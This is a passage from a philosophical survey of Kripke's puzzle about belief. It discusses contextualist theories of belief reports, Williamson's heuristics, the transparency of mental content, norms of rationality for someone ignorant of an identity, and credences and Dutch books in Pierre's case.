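This looks like a proof of the Russellian view, since the man turns out to have a belief that he would sincerely deny having. A Fregean can reply that the woman's statement in step 2 identifies whom his belief is about without specifying how he thinks of her. If we read the conclusion the same way, it doesn't follow that he was in a position to warn her over the phone.

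Contextualists can accept both the conclusion and the man's original denial. While he and the woman are just talking, "I do not believe that you are in danger" is true because it concerns his notion of the person on the phone. The words "the person watching you" then draw attention to the notion he has from seeing her, and "I believe that you are in danger" is true because it concerns that second notion. Each step of the argument seems acceptable because the word "believe" stays the same when the notion changes.

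Richard later criticised his own argument and, in 1990, published a theory on which a belief report works rather like a translation. The reporter's words, together with the things they refer to, have to match a combination of the same kind in the believer's mind. Whether they match depends on the conversation. "London" can stand in for Pierre's "Londres" when we are discussing French opinions of English cities, but not when we are explaining why he dislikes his neighbourhood. Constantinescu also restricted the translation of "Londres", but his restriction depended on what Pierre knew, whereas Richard's depends on the interests of the people reporting Pierre's beliefs. Pierre's friends in Paris therefore cause no special difficulty for Richard's theory.

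### Pierre in three conversations

Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman have worked out a contextualist theory in more detail. Goodman and Lederman (2020), in *Perspectivism*, start from a simple model in which people think in mental sentences. A person accepts some of these sentences and not others, and two of them can have the same meaning without the person realising it. Each conversation supplies a *perspective*, which is a set of mental sentences. The rule for belief reports is then:

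"S believes that p" is true in a conversation if and only if S accepts some mental sentence that is in the conversation's perspective and means that p.

Let A be the mental name for London that Pierre acquired in France, and B the one he acquired in England. He accepts "A is pretty" and "B is not pretty", but not "B is pretty" or "A is not pretty". Since A and B both refer to London, "A is pretty" and "B is pretty" both mean that London is pretty.

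Suppose an old friend of Pierre's wants to give him a calendar with views of the city he used to talk about in France. "He'll like it," somebody says. "He believes that London is pretty." The relevant perspective contains sentences with A and none with B, so the report is true. In London, a neighbour asks why Pierre never goes for a walk, and somebody answers that he doesn't believe that London is pretty. This perspective contains sentences with B and none with A, so the denial is also true. In a third conversation, philosophers are discussing the whole story, and both names are relevant.

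| Report | Friend's conversation (A) | Neighbour's conversation (B) | Philosophers' conversation (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre believes that London is pretty | true | false | true |
| Pierre believes that London is not pretty | false | true | true |
| Pierre does not believe that London is pretty | false | true | false |

The reporter's contradiction disappears because no column makes both the first and third reports true. Kripke's derivation would combine a report from the friend's conversation with a denial from the neighbour's. The last column matches Salmon's verdicts. Goodman and Lederman describe his kind of view as a limiting case of theirs, with a single perspective that contains every mental sentence.

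A perspective can also change in the middle of a sentence, just as the time that "now" refers to can. "Nour is sitting now, and Nour is not sitting now" can be true if Nour stands up while somebody is saying it. Similarly, "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies" can be true if the perspective changes between the two halves.

Such a shift can happen without a change of name. Goodman and Lederman adapt a story from Schiffer about a thief called Shorty, who steals Thelma's purse. She doesn't get a good look at him but sees him limp away. Shorty arrives early for the police line-up so that she won't see him walk, and she fails to pick him out. Later, in a bar, a friend of his explains that Thelma knew that Shorty limped, so he got there early, and that because she didn't see him come in, she didn't know that Shorty limped. Both remarks sound true, even though both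 use the words "Shorty limped". The friend relies on his listeners to see that the first remark concerns the man running off with the purse and the second concerns the man in the line-up.

Fregeans have to explain this too. If "Shorty" has a sense in each remark, the sense must change between them, so Fregeans must also say that what the friend is reporting depends on the conversation. Goodman and Lederman think ordinary confusions about identity are usually like Thelma's. We rarely have two names that everyone associates with two ways of thinking about somebody, as we do with Superman and Clark Kent.

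### The price of perspectives

Goodman and Lederman explain how we can still ask general questions about belief, such as whether knowing something implies believing it, even if "believes" can change so easily. They evaluate every part of a principle in the same context, and call the principle good if all its instances are then true in every context. The principle that knowledge implies belief is good in this sense, provided that people accept every mental sentence they know. If "Pierre knows that p" is true in some context, then the perspective contains a mental sentence that means that p and that he knows. He also accepts that sentence, so "Pierre believes that p" is true in the same context.

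Other principles fail, including the principle that nobody who believes that p also believes that not-p. The third column of the table is a counterexample, even if we suppose that nobody ever accepts a mental sentence along with its own negation. Goodman and Lederman suggest that when philosophers say they are "setting aside identity confusion", they may be restricting such principles to contexts where the perspective doesn't bring the confusion out. The principles can then still apply to people like Pierre, who are confused about something.

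David Braun objects that ordinary speakers have no sophisticated thoughts about other people's mental representations when they report beliefs. Goodman and Lederman reply that speakers don't need to think about sets of mental sentences, but often have in mind a particular way the believer thinks of something, as Shorty's friend does. They propose that the conversation determines a stock of mental words, and that the perspective contains every sentence that can be built from those words.

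This proposal has the awkward result that "Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark" is false. Both of her mental names for the man are relevant to this report, so both belong to the stock. "Superman is Superman" then also belongs to the perspective. It has the same meaning as "Superman is Clark", and Lois knows it, so she counts as knowing that Superman is Clark. The same reasoning makes "Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London" false, although Kripke's puzzle depends on his ignorance of this.

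Goodman and Lederman accept the result. They argue that people rarely use such sentences outside philosophy, and that speakers make far fewer mistakes on their theory than on Salmon's. Both claims are plausible. But contextualism still does not vindicate what everyone wants to say about Pierre, because it too has to explain why competent speakers get a simple sentence wrong.

### Judging reports by quick rules

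Williamson thinks that once a theory needs such an explanation, we should see how much the explanation can cover by itself. He looks for the source of the error in Kripke's own principles. Kripke treated the disquotation principle as close to self-evident but suspected that some clever reader would find an exception, and Williamson offers a few. A normal speaker may misread a sentence with several negations and, even after reflection, assent to the opposite of what they believe. The strengthened principle is even more vulnerable, because a habitual liar can believe something without being disposed to assent to it sincerely.

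Williamson concludes that these principles are *heuristics*, quick rules of judgement that usually give the right answer but can fail systematically. He compares them to the way our visual system uses colour boundaries to work out the shapes of objects. This normally works well, but camouflage can make it fail.

He suspects that people use something simpler than either of Kripke's principles:

Speakers assent to "p" if and only if they believe that p.

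Kripke's added conditions on normality, reflection, sincerity and reticence would then protect against known exceptions. They are also hard to check in other people, while assent is easy to observe. People understand more about belief than the simple rule, since they can recognise exceptions when they meet them, but they may use the rule without noticing.

This rule covers only belief, but the same puzzles arise for hoping, fearing and knowing. Williamson therefore describes a more general heuristic, called "Just Ask", in which we find out whether somebody hopes that p by asking them, "Do you hope that p?" For belief, this differs slightly from asking whether p. An honest agnostic will answer "No" to "Do you believe that there is a god?" but "I don't know" to "Is there a god?" For knowledge, the rule needs some adjustment, because we often ask what someone knows in order to learn the fact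 ourselves. For example, a passenger who doesn't know will ask, "Do you know whether the train stops at Ardlui?"

All these rules are *language-sensitive*. Even if "p" and "q" express the same proposition, a rational person can answer "Yes" when we ask about p and "No" when we ask about q. The rules then lead us to say that the person both believes and doesn't believe that proposition. By contrast, the principle that nobody knows that p unless it is true that p never gives conflicting results for two sentences with the same content, as long as we apply it correctly.

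We can't ask Pierre whether London is pretty, but we can imagine his answers, much as we do with characters in a novel. He would say yes in French and no in English. The simple rule supports both verdicts and gives us no way to choose between them. Like Salmon, Williamson accepts the positive verdict. Williamson takes the denial to be an understandable mistake, like those people make when a reliable method fails.

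We also have other ways of finding out what someone believes. A cat jumps into a full bath because she believes it is empty. A robin attacks his reflection because he believes the bird in the mirror is a rival, and he doesn't think of that bird as himself. Williamson accepts that distinguishing the guises under which the robin thinks of himself helps us understand his mind, but denies that the English verb "believe" has a hidden argument place for guises.

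He supports this with an imaginary species that has no language and eats only gorse. On many theories of mind, these animals can believe that gorse has yellow flowers. If a report of their belief doesn't depend on a guise, it would be odd for English to have a special mechanism for when somebody doesn't realize that furze is gorse. This argument counts against versions of contextualism that treat guises as English sentences. It is weaker against Goodman and Lederman, since an animal might have mental representations without a public language. They can also point to Thelma as evidence that the mechanism is useful outside philosophers' examples.

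### Overfitting and underfitting

Williamson suspects that theories of belief reports are overfitted. An overfitted scientific model has enough adjustable parameters to match all the available data, including the measurement errors, but doesn't explain what produced the data. Philosophers describe a case, collect judgements about which reports are true, and look for meanings that make all the judgements correct. If some of those judgements are errors produced by a heuristic, a theory that makes them correct is more complicated than it should be.

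He recommends working out which heuristics people use before deciding which judgements a theory has to fit, and giving more weight to a theory's simplicity and strength. He doesn't think errors in ordinary judgements are a reason to ignore them all, just as visual illusions aren't a reason for scientists to stop using their eyes. He has taken a similar approach to conditionals, vagueness and paradoxes about truth.

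A theory can also be too simple to explain important data. Stern calls this underfitting in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*. The main example is an argument by Scott Soames about ancient observers who did not know that Hesperus was Phosphorus. They believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and that "Phosphorus" referred to Phosphorus. If we can substitute one name for the other, they believed that both names referred to Hesperus. Suppose that a proposition is just the set of possible worlds where it is true. In every world where both names refer to Hesperus, there is something that both names refer to. The conjunction of these two claims is therefore the same proposition as the first claim alone, so the ancients believed the conjunction too. If people who believe a conjunction also believe its parts, the ancients believed that the two names referred to the same thing, which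 seems plainly false.

Soames blames the view that propositions are sets of worlds, and Russellians can avoid the conclusion by giving propositions more structure. Williamson cannot, because he prefers sets of worlds for their simplicity. He has to accept that the ancients had this belief and explain why they seem not to have had it. His rule offers an explanation, since they would have said no if asked whether one thing bore both names. But he needs similar explanations for a great many judgements. On his view, for example, anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 also knows, strictly speaking, the truth that Fermat's Last Theorem expresses.

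Stern tentatively concludes that neither conversational hints nor heuristics offer a promising explanation of the judgement about the ancients. He keeps sets of worlds and instead proposes a contextualist theory, on which the worlds that count as fitting a person's beliefs depend on the context.

I think Stern is right to worry about how much Williamson's explanation can explain away. If people reject any report that the believer would reject, they will do so whatever the report means. This habit is compatible with Salmon's structured propositions, sets of worlds and even coarser views, so it gives no reason to prefer any one of them. Williamson's case for sets of worlds has to rest on their other advantages.

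### What people say and what experiments could test

Contextualism and heuristics both predict that people will deny some belief reports, which gives them an advantage over the idea that people merely avoid misleading ones. Williamson points out that people don't just avoid saying that Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers, but say that she doesn't believe it. Sentences that are merely misleading don't get this response. "The professor is sober this morning" suggests that the professor is often drunk, so someone who knows that he never drinks may avoid saying it, but won't say that he is *not* sober this morning. Nor do people who deny that Penny has the belief seem to be correcting a choice of words, as in "The food wasn't good, it was great." Salmon, who thinks that speakers mistake what such a report conveys for its literal meaning, must explain why they rarely make that mistake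 elsewhere. Since contextualism and heuristics both predict the denials, this evidence doesn't help us choose between them.

Our confusion about Pierre may be more informative. Williamson argues that if "believes" simply changed with the conversation, Kripke's question shouldn't puzzle anyone so badly. Someone who hears "Is it raining?" on a call from abroad just asks, "Where?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, maintains that someone asked whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent can just as naturally ask whether the speaker means the pianist or the politician. People who have heard Peter's whole story may well ask this. But few readers seem to find this kind of reply obvious when Kripke asks about Pierre, which gives Williamson some support.

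Thelma's case supports the contextualists. A rule sensitive only to wording should give one verdict on "Thelma knew that Shorty limped", because the wording never changes. Williamson could reply that we imagine asking her first about the man running away and then about the man in the line-up. But then Shorty's friend has to get his listeners to imagine the right question each time, and nobody in the bar seems to make a mistake. Choosing the question here looks very much like what contextualists mean by settling the context.

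The philosopher Jennifer Saul noticed that people resist swapping names even in sentences that aren't about anyone's beliefs. Her examples include "Clark went into the phone booth and Superman came out" and "Superman is more successful with women than Clark is." Replacing "Clark" with "Superman" in the second sentence makes it impossible. Yet the original seems true, and it contains no verb like "believes" that could introduce a notion or a perspective. The resistance must therefore have some other source, at least in these sentences.

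Braun and Saul suggested that people compare the contents of two mental files without attending to the fact that both are about one man. They compared this to the "Moses illusion". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took into the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some writers produce such sentences precisely because they have the identity in mind. The historian Orlando Figes wrote that Shostakovich maintained his connections to the traditions of St Petersburg even though he had to live in Leningrad. Changing "Leningrad" to "St Petersburg" would ruin the sentence, and Figes had clearly not forgotten that they are the same city. On the encyclopedia's alternative account, Saul's first sentence means that the man went in dressed as Clark and came out dressed as Superman.

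If that is correct, names can bring in different aspects of a thing even outside belief reports, and contextualism looks less like a device made for a few philosophical puzzles. If Braun and Saul are correct, competent speakers make systematic mistakes about simple sentences, which is why Williamson cites Saul. But his own heuristics can't explain these mistakes, because the sentences don't attribute an attitude to anyone. He would need a second source of error, yet he criticises theories that combine context-dependence with error for needing two mechanisms. Goodman and Lederman take Saul's examples as a reason for caution about pairs like "Superman" and "Clark", which is another reason to give more weight to Thelma.

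According to Williamson, Hannes Rakoczy and three colleagues reported in 2015 that children begin to understand that belief reports are sensitive to guises at the age of four or five, when they also begin to understand that beliefs can be false. The finding suggests that sensitivity to guises is part of a basic understanding of belief and not a later refinement. It fits poorly with the idea that we treat "Superman" and "Clark" differently only because we have an expert grasp of conversational hints. But it doesn't settle whether children are learning a verb whose meaning depends on context or a rule about what people will assent to.

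An experiment on adults could help decide between the two explanations by keeping a report the same and changing the conversation around it. One group would hear about the friend with the calendar and another about the neighbour, and both would judge whether "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true. Contextualists predict that the groups will answer differently and, more importantly, that people who later hear both conversations will stand by both answers, as they would with "It is raining" said in two cities. If people instead feel that they have contradicted themselves and withdraw one answer, that would favour Williamson's explanation.

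A second experiment could make the believer's way of thinking irrelevant and test whether it still affects people's answers. Suppose a botanist wants to count the villagers who know what colour gorse flowers are, under whatever name they know the plant. Penny knows the colour of furze flowers but would say "I don't know" if asked about gorse. For a contextualist, the botanist's purpose makes both of her ways of thinking count, so competent speakers should include her. If many people leave her out, then correct themselves when reminded of what she knows about furze, they probably first answered by imagining what she would say.

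## What rationality requires of someone who does not know an identity

However we report Pierre's beliefs, he seems to reason well. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees about that, but their theories need different accounts of what reasoning well involves. Three norms give different verdicts on him:

- The *content norm*: never believe a proposition and also its negation.
- The *guise norm*: never believe a proposition and its negation under guises that reveal the conflict, as "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" do for most English speakers.
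- The *reflection norm*: never keep a conflict among your beliefs that you could find by reflection alone.

In the reflection norm, "could find" has to mean what an ordinary thinker could find with reasonable effort. Goldstein's *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions beliefs whose inconsistency only a Sherlock Holmes could work out. It isn't irrational to lack Holmes's powers.

The table applies the norms to Pierre, counting propositions in the Russellian way.

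| Pierre's situation | Content norm | Guise norm | Reflection norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't know that Londres is London | breaks it | keeps it | keeps it |
| He has learned it, but holds on to both beliefs without drawing any conclusion | breaks it | keeps it | breaks it, once he has had time to think |
| He has concluded "London is pretty" and still accepts "London is not pretty" | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
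| He has given up one of the beliefs | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

Learning the identity changes what Pierre ought to do, yet he violates the content norm both before and after he learns it. A defender of the norm can say that ignorance excused him before and no longer does, which is close to Salmon's remark that his violation is excused. But then the norm works like the rule that we should believe only what is true. Ignorance excuses breaches of that rule too, and we don't call a person irrational just for having a false belief.

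The guise norm seems too weak by itself. When Pierre first accepts "Londres is London", he has three beliefs that can't all be true, but no two of them are plainly negations of each other. He doesn't break the guise norm until he also infers "London is pretty", and only the reflection norm requires him to make that inference.

Fregeans can keep the content norm because they distinguish propositions so finely that the norm forbids much the same combinations of beliefs as the guise norm. Lewis can keep it for the real objects of Pierre's beliefs, and Olsson keeps it by denying that Pierre has one of the two beliefs. Salmon and Williamson have to judge Pierre's rationality by one of the other norms. So do relationists, unless they count only coordinated beliefs as contradictory. For contextualists, the content norm holds in conversations that don't bring out Pierre's confusion. Anyone who relies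 on the guise norm needs to distinguish guises more finely than sentences, because of Peter's case.

### Antoine and Anthony

Verdejo (2012), in *Pierre's Rational and Public Beliefs*, sees little reason to doubt the content norm but argues that the Fregean way of keeping it makes some disagreements hard to explain. Antoine, a logician in Paris who has never been to London, says "Londres est jolie". Anthony, a logician who lives in an ugly part of London, says "London is not pretty". They have never met, but they clearly disagree about London. Antoine is in the position Pierre was in before he left France, and Anthony is in the position Pierre is in now. So if Pierre's two beliefs have compatible contents, Antoine's and Anthony's do too, and it is hard to say what they disagree about.

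Chalmers answers that people believe that London is pretty if they endorse some proposition suitably related to the one the report expresses. On this account, Antoine and Anthony disagree because one believes that London is pretty and the other believes that it isn't, although the propositions they endorse are compatible. Verdejo replies that by the same reasoning Pierre disagrees with himself about London, and that no rational person does that.

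It is not clear why a rational person couldn't disagree with themselves. Verdejo treats the ban on this as a consequence of the content norm, so someone who judges rationality by the guise norm has no reason to accept it. The case of Antoine and Anthony shows that beliefs need a kind of content coarse enough that two people can disagree about it, but we don't have to use that content to judge whether one person is coherent.

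### Can a good logician always find a contradiction?

Kripke objected to attributing both beliefs to Pierre because, he argued, anyone can in principle notice and correct contradictory beliefs. Pierre can know by logic that a thought conflicts with its own negation. But to notice the contradiction, he also has to recognise that what he thinks in English is the negation of what he thinks in French. Kripke is therefore assuming that thinkers can tell by reflection whether two of their thoughts have the same content.

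Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, divides this assumption into two claims. According to the *transparency of sameness*, if two of a thinker's thoughts have the same content, the thinker can know this without relying on outer experience. According to the *transparency of difference*, if the thoughts have different contents, the thinker can know that in the same way.

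The case for transparency starts from the difference between lacking information and mishandling it. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian imagines scientists who secretly put someone's brain in a vat and feed it ordinary-seeming experiences. The victim's beliefs about his surroundings are now mostly false, but he handles his information correctly. It would be irrational for him to start believing he was in a vat, even though he would then be right more often.

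On the traditional account of handling information correctly, a rational person may believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that H₂O does not, because it takes chemistry to discover the conflict. But a rational person won't believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that water does not. This distinction is useful only if we can recognise a real contradiction by reflection. If we sometimes needed a chemist or an atlas to recognise one, people with contradictory beliefs might merely lack information, like the brain in the vat.

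On the Millian view, names plainly violate the transparency of sameness, as Peter's two beliefs about Paderewski show. A Fregean who agrees with the philosopher Tyler Burge about concepts can't rely on transparency either. Fregean contents seem safer, because Frege treated two thoughts as different whenever a rational person could accept one and reject the other, but Burge argued that people can have a concept through their community even if they misunderstand it. Following Brian Loar, Boghossian describes Paul, who learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and accepts that all chats have tails. Later he meets his English cousins' tailless Manx cat and accepts that not all cats have tails. On Burge's view, Paul has applied one concept twice without being able to tell that it is the same one.

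Burge also described people whose surroundings change without their noticing. Suppose somebody secretly moves a man to Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain the water-like liquid XYZ. After some years, when he says "water" about his new surroundings, he is talking about XYZ, but his childhood memories are still about water. He remembers a lake on Earth, looks at one on Twin Earth, and reasons that there was water in that lake and there is water in this one, so both lakes contain water. On Boghossian's account, he has committed a fallacy by treating two concepts as one. Pierre makes the opposite mistake of taking one content for two, so he refuses a valid inference, and neither man can find his mistake just by thinking.

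In *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, Frances (1999) considers someone who knows only that einsteinium is an element and that fermium is an element. These are different elements, but heavy elements have often had two names, so this person may well wonder whether the two beliefs are the same belief, and they can't find out by reflection.

Some philosophers deny that the traveller reasons badly. Michael Tye once argued that the traveller's new concept replaces the old one. Burge replied that memory carries a single concept through the whole inference, but then the order in which the traveller thinks of his premises seems to determine which concept it is. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria accept that the traveller is not rational, and say that rationality, like morality, depends partly on luck. Mark Sainsbury and Tye later proposed that he is rational because he reasonably treats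 his two uses of "water" as uses of one concept.

Boghossian asks what this treating involves. If it is a belief about concepts, many ordinary thinkers don't have it, and the belief would also have to be rational, which starts a regress. If it is only behaving as though the reasoning were valid, the standard is too low. A television pundit once praised self-reliance by saying that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. He behaved as though his remarks were consistent, but he would have seen that they weren't if he had thought for a moment.

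The reflection norm separates the pundit from Pierre, because the pundit could have found his conflict by thinking. Boghossian would object that this assumes sameness of content can be hidden from reflection. The objection is fair in the traveller's case, where it is disputed which concepts he has, but it has less force for names. If "London" and "Londres" contribute only a city to Pierre's thoughts, the sameness is hidden from him, and Boghossian regards it as obvious that this can happen in such cases. On the mental files account, a thinker can also treat two thoughts as being about one thing without any belief about concepts, by combining entries from one file. Kripke's premise is then true only of conflicts between thoughts that a thinker treats in this way, which excludes Pierre's conflict.

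### What Penny's evidence includes

If contents are not transparent, then evidence may not be either. Williamson argues for this with the example of Penny, who saw yellow flowers on the shrub she calls "furze". Her evidence therefore includes the proposition that furze has yellow flowers. She says yes when asked whether it includes this proposition, but when asked whether it includes the proposition that gorse has yellow flowers, she says no, or that she doesn't know. But if "furze" and "gorse" contribute the same thing to a proposition, both questions are about one proposition, and her evidence includes it.

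Penny still knows what her evidence includes, because she knows it under the guise of the sentence with "furze". She also doubts the same thing under the guise of the sentence with "gorse". If she is convinced that the shrubs are different, she even has contradictory beliefs about her own evidence.

Someone can fail to know what his evidence includes even when there is no identity for him to be ignorant of. Dominic knows that K2 is 8,611 metres high and suspects, wrongly, that Kangchenjunga is the same mountain. His evidence does not include the proposition that Kangchenjunga is 8,611 metres high, but he can't know this, because for all he knows it is the same proposition as the one about K2. Williamson adds that this would be so even if Frege were right, as long as Dominic didn't know that he was.

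We can't fix this by saying that people can always tell which guises their evidence comes under. Peter's case shows that this is false if guises are words, and it is also false if they are mental files, because people like Pat can't always tell how many files they have. Williamson also thinks that guises are the wrong things to compare when we weigh evidence. What you see when you look at a tree may strongly support the hypothesis that it is dead, but a visual experience and an English sentence have little in common except what they represent about the tree.

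A careful thinker can't always know whether she is following a norm that requires her to fit her beliefs to her evidence. The reflection norm is less demanding for Penny, because it requires her to remove only the conflicts she could find by thinking, and she couldn't find this one that way.

### Knowing the premises and missing the conclusion

Salmon gave up the principle that a rational person who believes something may also believe its obvious consequences. Frances argues that we must also give up a similar principle about knowledge. According to this *closure principle*, if a highly rational person knows that P, knows that P entails Q, and considers whether this gives them reason to believe Q, then they are in a position to know that Q.

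In the counterexample, another man called Peter has heard of Geoffrey Hellman, a philosopher of mathematics, and separately of a pianist called Hellman, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He knows that Hellman, the pianist, lives in Minneapolis. He also knows that if Hellman, the philosopher, lives there, the city has a resident philosopher of mathematics. He can see that premises of this form entail the conclusion that Minneapolis has a resident philosopher of mathematics. But he thinks the philosopher lives in St Paul, and he firmly believes that Minneapolis has no philosopher of mathematics.

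This has the same structure as Pierre's reasoning about New York. It is awkward even for a view like Salmon's, on which people often believe things they deny. Peter has no second name for Minneapolis and accepts no sentence that expresses the conclusion, so he does not believe it under any guise. If he came to believe it now, he would explicitly contradict himself.

The example differs from the usual objections to closure because Peter would be irrational to believe the conclusion. In the best known of these objections, a zoo visitor knows that an animal is a zebra but perhaps doesn't know that it is not a cleverly painted mule. The visitor can at least rationally believe that it is not a painted mule, and the dispute is over whether that belief is well enough supported.

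To save the principle, someone could deny that Peter has one of the beliefs about Hellman. Frances points out that this denial has to extend to Peter's beliefs about what he believes. Peter insists that he is certain what he believes about Hellman, so anyone who says he is wrong has to explain his mistake. The mistake can't just be a false belief about his own beliefs. He would say with equal confidence that he believes Hellman is a pianist and that he doesn't believe this, so the reason for denying him the original beliefs is equally a reason for denying him these beliefs about them.

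A Fregean can instead restate the principle for finer contents. Peter is then not a counterexample, because his belief about the pianist does not match the antecedent of his conditional. Frances sees no need for a second kind of content and tries adding the condition that the thinker must also be disposed to say that the first part of "P entails Q" is the same as their belief that P. Even this may not be enough, because a confused logic student might say they are the same because he thinks that only the words matter, and conclude that he is irrational.

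Closure matters outside this dispute because sceptics use it. If I know that I have two children, and this entails that I haven't always been a brain in a vat, then by closure I can also know that I haven't always been a brain in a vat. The sceptic argues that I can't know this, so I don't know that I have two children. Peter's case does little to answer this argument. The argument doesn't depend on anyone taking one thing for two, so a sceptic can use the more careful version of closure.

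### Was Pierre careless?

Goldstein doesn't think Pierre reasoned well in the first place. In his view, if Pierre learned that Londres is London, he wouldn't simply drop one belief and keep the other, because his evidence for each is about equally good. He would probably realise that he had been hasty and that neither body of evidence was good enough, and say that London is beautiful in parts. Goldstein thinks Pierre's neighbours should have been more cautious too.

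That is a believable account of what Pierre should think after he learns the identity, but it doesn't show that he was careless before. Until then, as far as he can see, his French magazines have no bearing on the city he lives in. Afterwards, each body of evidence counts against the belief he based on the other. Evidence that was enough to support a belief can stop being enough when a person learns something new.

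Sometimes, too, no reasonable check is available. Suppose an ancient astronomer inherits two careful tables, one recording the greatest brightness of the evening star, Hesperus, and the other that of the morning star, Phosphorus. An old copying error in one table leads him to conclude that Hesperus sometimes outshines every other star and that Phosphorus never does. He could check his sums, compare copies and consult his colleagues, but nobody alive could tell him that the two are one planet. If he should have withheld judgement, then so should anyone who relies on records that might contain a mistake. One of two contradictory beliefs is always false, so no amount of caution could guarantee that he would avoid holding such a pair unless it made him infallible.

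Pierre would be careless if he had a good reason to check and ignored it. Suppose he walks past Buckingham Palace and notices that it looks exactly like the picture of "le Palais de Buckingham" in his old magazine. He should then ask somebody. Failing to ask would be a fault in how he investigates, but the three norms are about whether his beliefs cohere.

### Having the identity but not using it

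Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis said his beliefs were in *fragments*, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. His beliefs about the direction of the street and the direction of the railway were in different fragments, and the belief that the two were parallel was in both. He had not used all three beliefs together. When he finally did, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

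Pierre can think about Londres and London together and say that Londres is pretty and London isn't. So although he can seem fragmented too, with one set of beliefs in French and another in English, what he lacks is the information that they are one city. A different Pierre might have learned at school that the English name for Londres is "London". He would get this right in a test, but it never occurs to him on the dirty streets around his flat. If asked whether Londres is London, this second Pierre will say "Of course" and realise that he has to change his mind about something, whereas Kripke's Pierre will say no, however long he thinks about it.

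Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, uses fragmentation to explain how people can have information for some purposes but not for others. Egan lists how to assess fragmented believers as one of the open problems. One approach is to demand coherence only within each fragment. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* keeps the core of a consistency requirement but rejects the idea of a single unified belief state. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* represents one state of mind by several sets of credences, each for a different kind of choice. This lets us judge people by everyday standards without expecting them to see every logical consequence.

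Rationality must require more than coherence inside each fragment, because the forgetful Pierre has that and still has something to correct. By the reflection norm, he is at fault and Kripke's Pierre isn't. The fault may be small, since nobody can review everything they know before each thought, but it becomes serious if a question brings the conflict to mind and he does nothing about it. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, denies that talk of fragments usually describes anything psychological. Even if that is right, the two Pierres would still say different things after thinking about their beliefs.

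### Pierre's travel plans

McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle is not specific to belief. Pierre might read about Kensington in a French book and want to visit "Londres", then read about Hackney in an English one and want not to visit London. Intention is a better parallel to belief than desire is. People often want to go to a party and also want to stay at home, and there is nothing wrong with their reasoning, but someone who intends both to be in a place on a certain day and not to be there has a plan that can't succeed.

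Suppose Pierre is tired of his neighbourhood and decides to leave London on 30 June and stay away all summer. He also decides to spend 10 July in Londres, which he has wanted to see since he was a boy. He plans to stay with his parents in Paris and join a French coach tour. If we report his intentions as we report beliefs, he intends to be in London on 10 July and also intends not to be there that day.

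This plan violates a content norm for intentions. Versions of the guise and reflection norms allow it, because no amount of thinking would show Pierre that the plan must fail. Following the content norm would also serve him badly here. Suppose that rational people take the easiest means to their ends. Pierre intends to be in London on 10 July and he is already there, so the easiest means is to stay at home. But if he cancelled his tickets now, he would expect to spend July in the city he wanted to leave and to miss the one he wanted to see. To make sense of what he should do, we have to consider how he thinks of the city in each part of his plan.

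Then his coach ticket arrives, printed in two languages, with "Londres" and "London" side by side. He can now find by thinking that his intentions conflict, and he has to give one of them up. Which one he gives up depends on why he had them. If he only wanted to see a pretty city, he may cancel the coach. If he has always wanted to see the palace, he may decide that one day in London won't spoil his summer, or take the bus there before he leaves.

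## Degrees of belief when one proposition has two guises

Most opinions are less definite than Pierre's have been so far. Philosophers describe them with *credences*, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose Pierre's credence is 0.9 when he considers "Londres est jolie" and 0.1 when he considers "London is pretty". On the Millian view, these sentences express one proposition, so what is his credence in it?

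Salmon could say that accepting a proposition under one guise is enough for full belief in it. Williamson points out that the same rule can't work for credence. If Pierre gives a proposition 0.9 under one guise and 0.1 under another, the rule implies that his credence in it is both 0.9 and 0.1. That is impossible, even if someone can perhaps believe both a proposition and its negation.

Other simple rules do little better. If we take the highest number, Pierre has credence 0.9 that London is pretty and 0.9 that it isn't, although the two should add up to 1. If we take the lowest, he has credence 0.1 in each. The average is 0.5 for each, which adds up to 1 but makes Pierre undecided, even though he answers confidently whichever name we use. His average credence that London is pretty would also rise if he learned a third name for the city and was as confident that the city was pretty under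 that name as he is under "Londres".

### A bet that Pierre must lose

Suppose anyone with credence 0.9 in a claim regards 0.90 as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Pierre buys a ticket on "Londres est jolie" from a French bookmaker for 0.90. He also sells an English bookmaker a ticket on "London is pretty" for 0.10, so he must pay 1 if London is pretty.

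| | London is pretty | London is not pretty |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket he bought for 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Ticket he sold for 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Pierre loses 0.80 whatever London is like. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they often argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability because people whose credences break those laws will accept a Dutch book. For example, someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't will pay 1.20 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't, and so lose 0.20. She can discover her mistake by thinking about the two tickets together.

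Pierre can't find anything wrong with his two tickets just by thinking about them. Someone could deliberately make him lose only if they knew that Londres is London, whereas anyone who knows the first customer's prices can exploit her. He is more like someone who bets on a race with a person who already knows the result.

A different horse could have won the race, but London could not have been a different city from Londres, so there is no possible situation in which Pierre comes out ahead. That doesn't make him irrational. Suppose a chemist sold a ticket on "Water is H₂O" for 0.50 before anyone knew what water was made of. If water is necessarily H₂O, she too was bound to lose, but 0.50 may still have been a sensible price given her evidence.

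### Worlds with two cities

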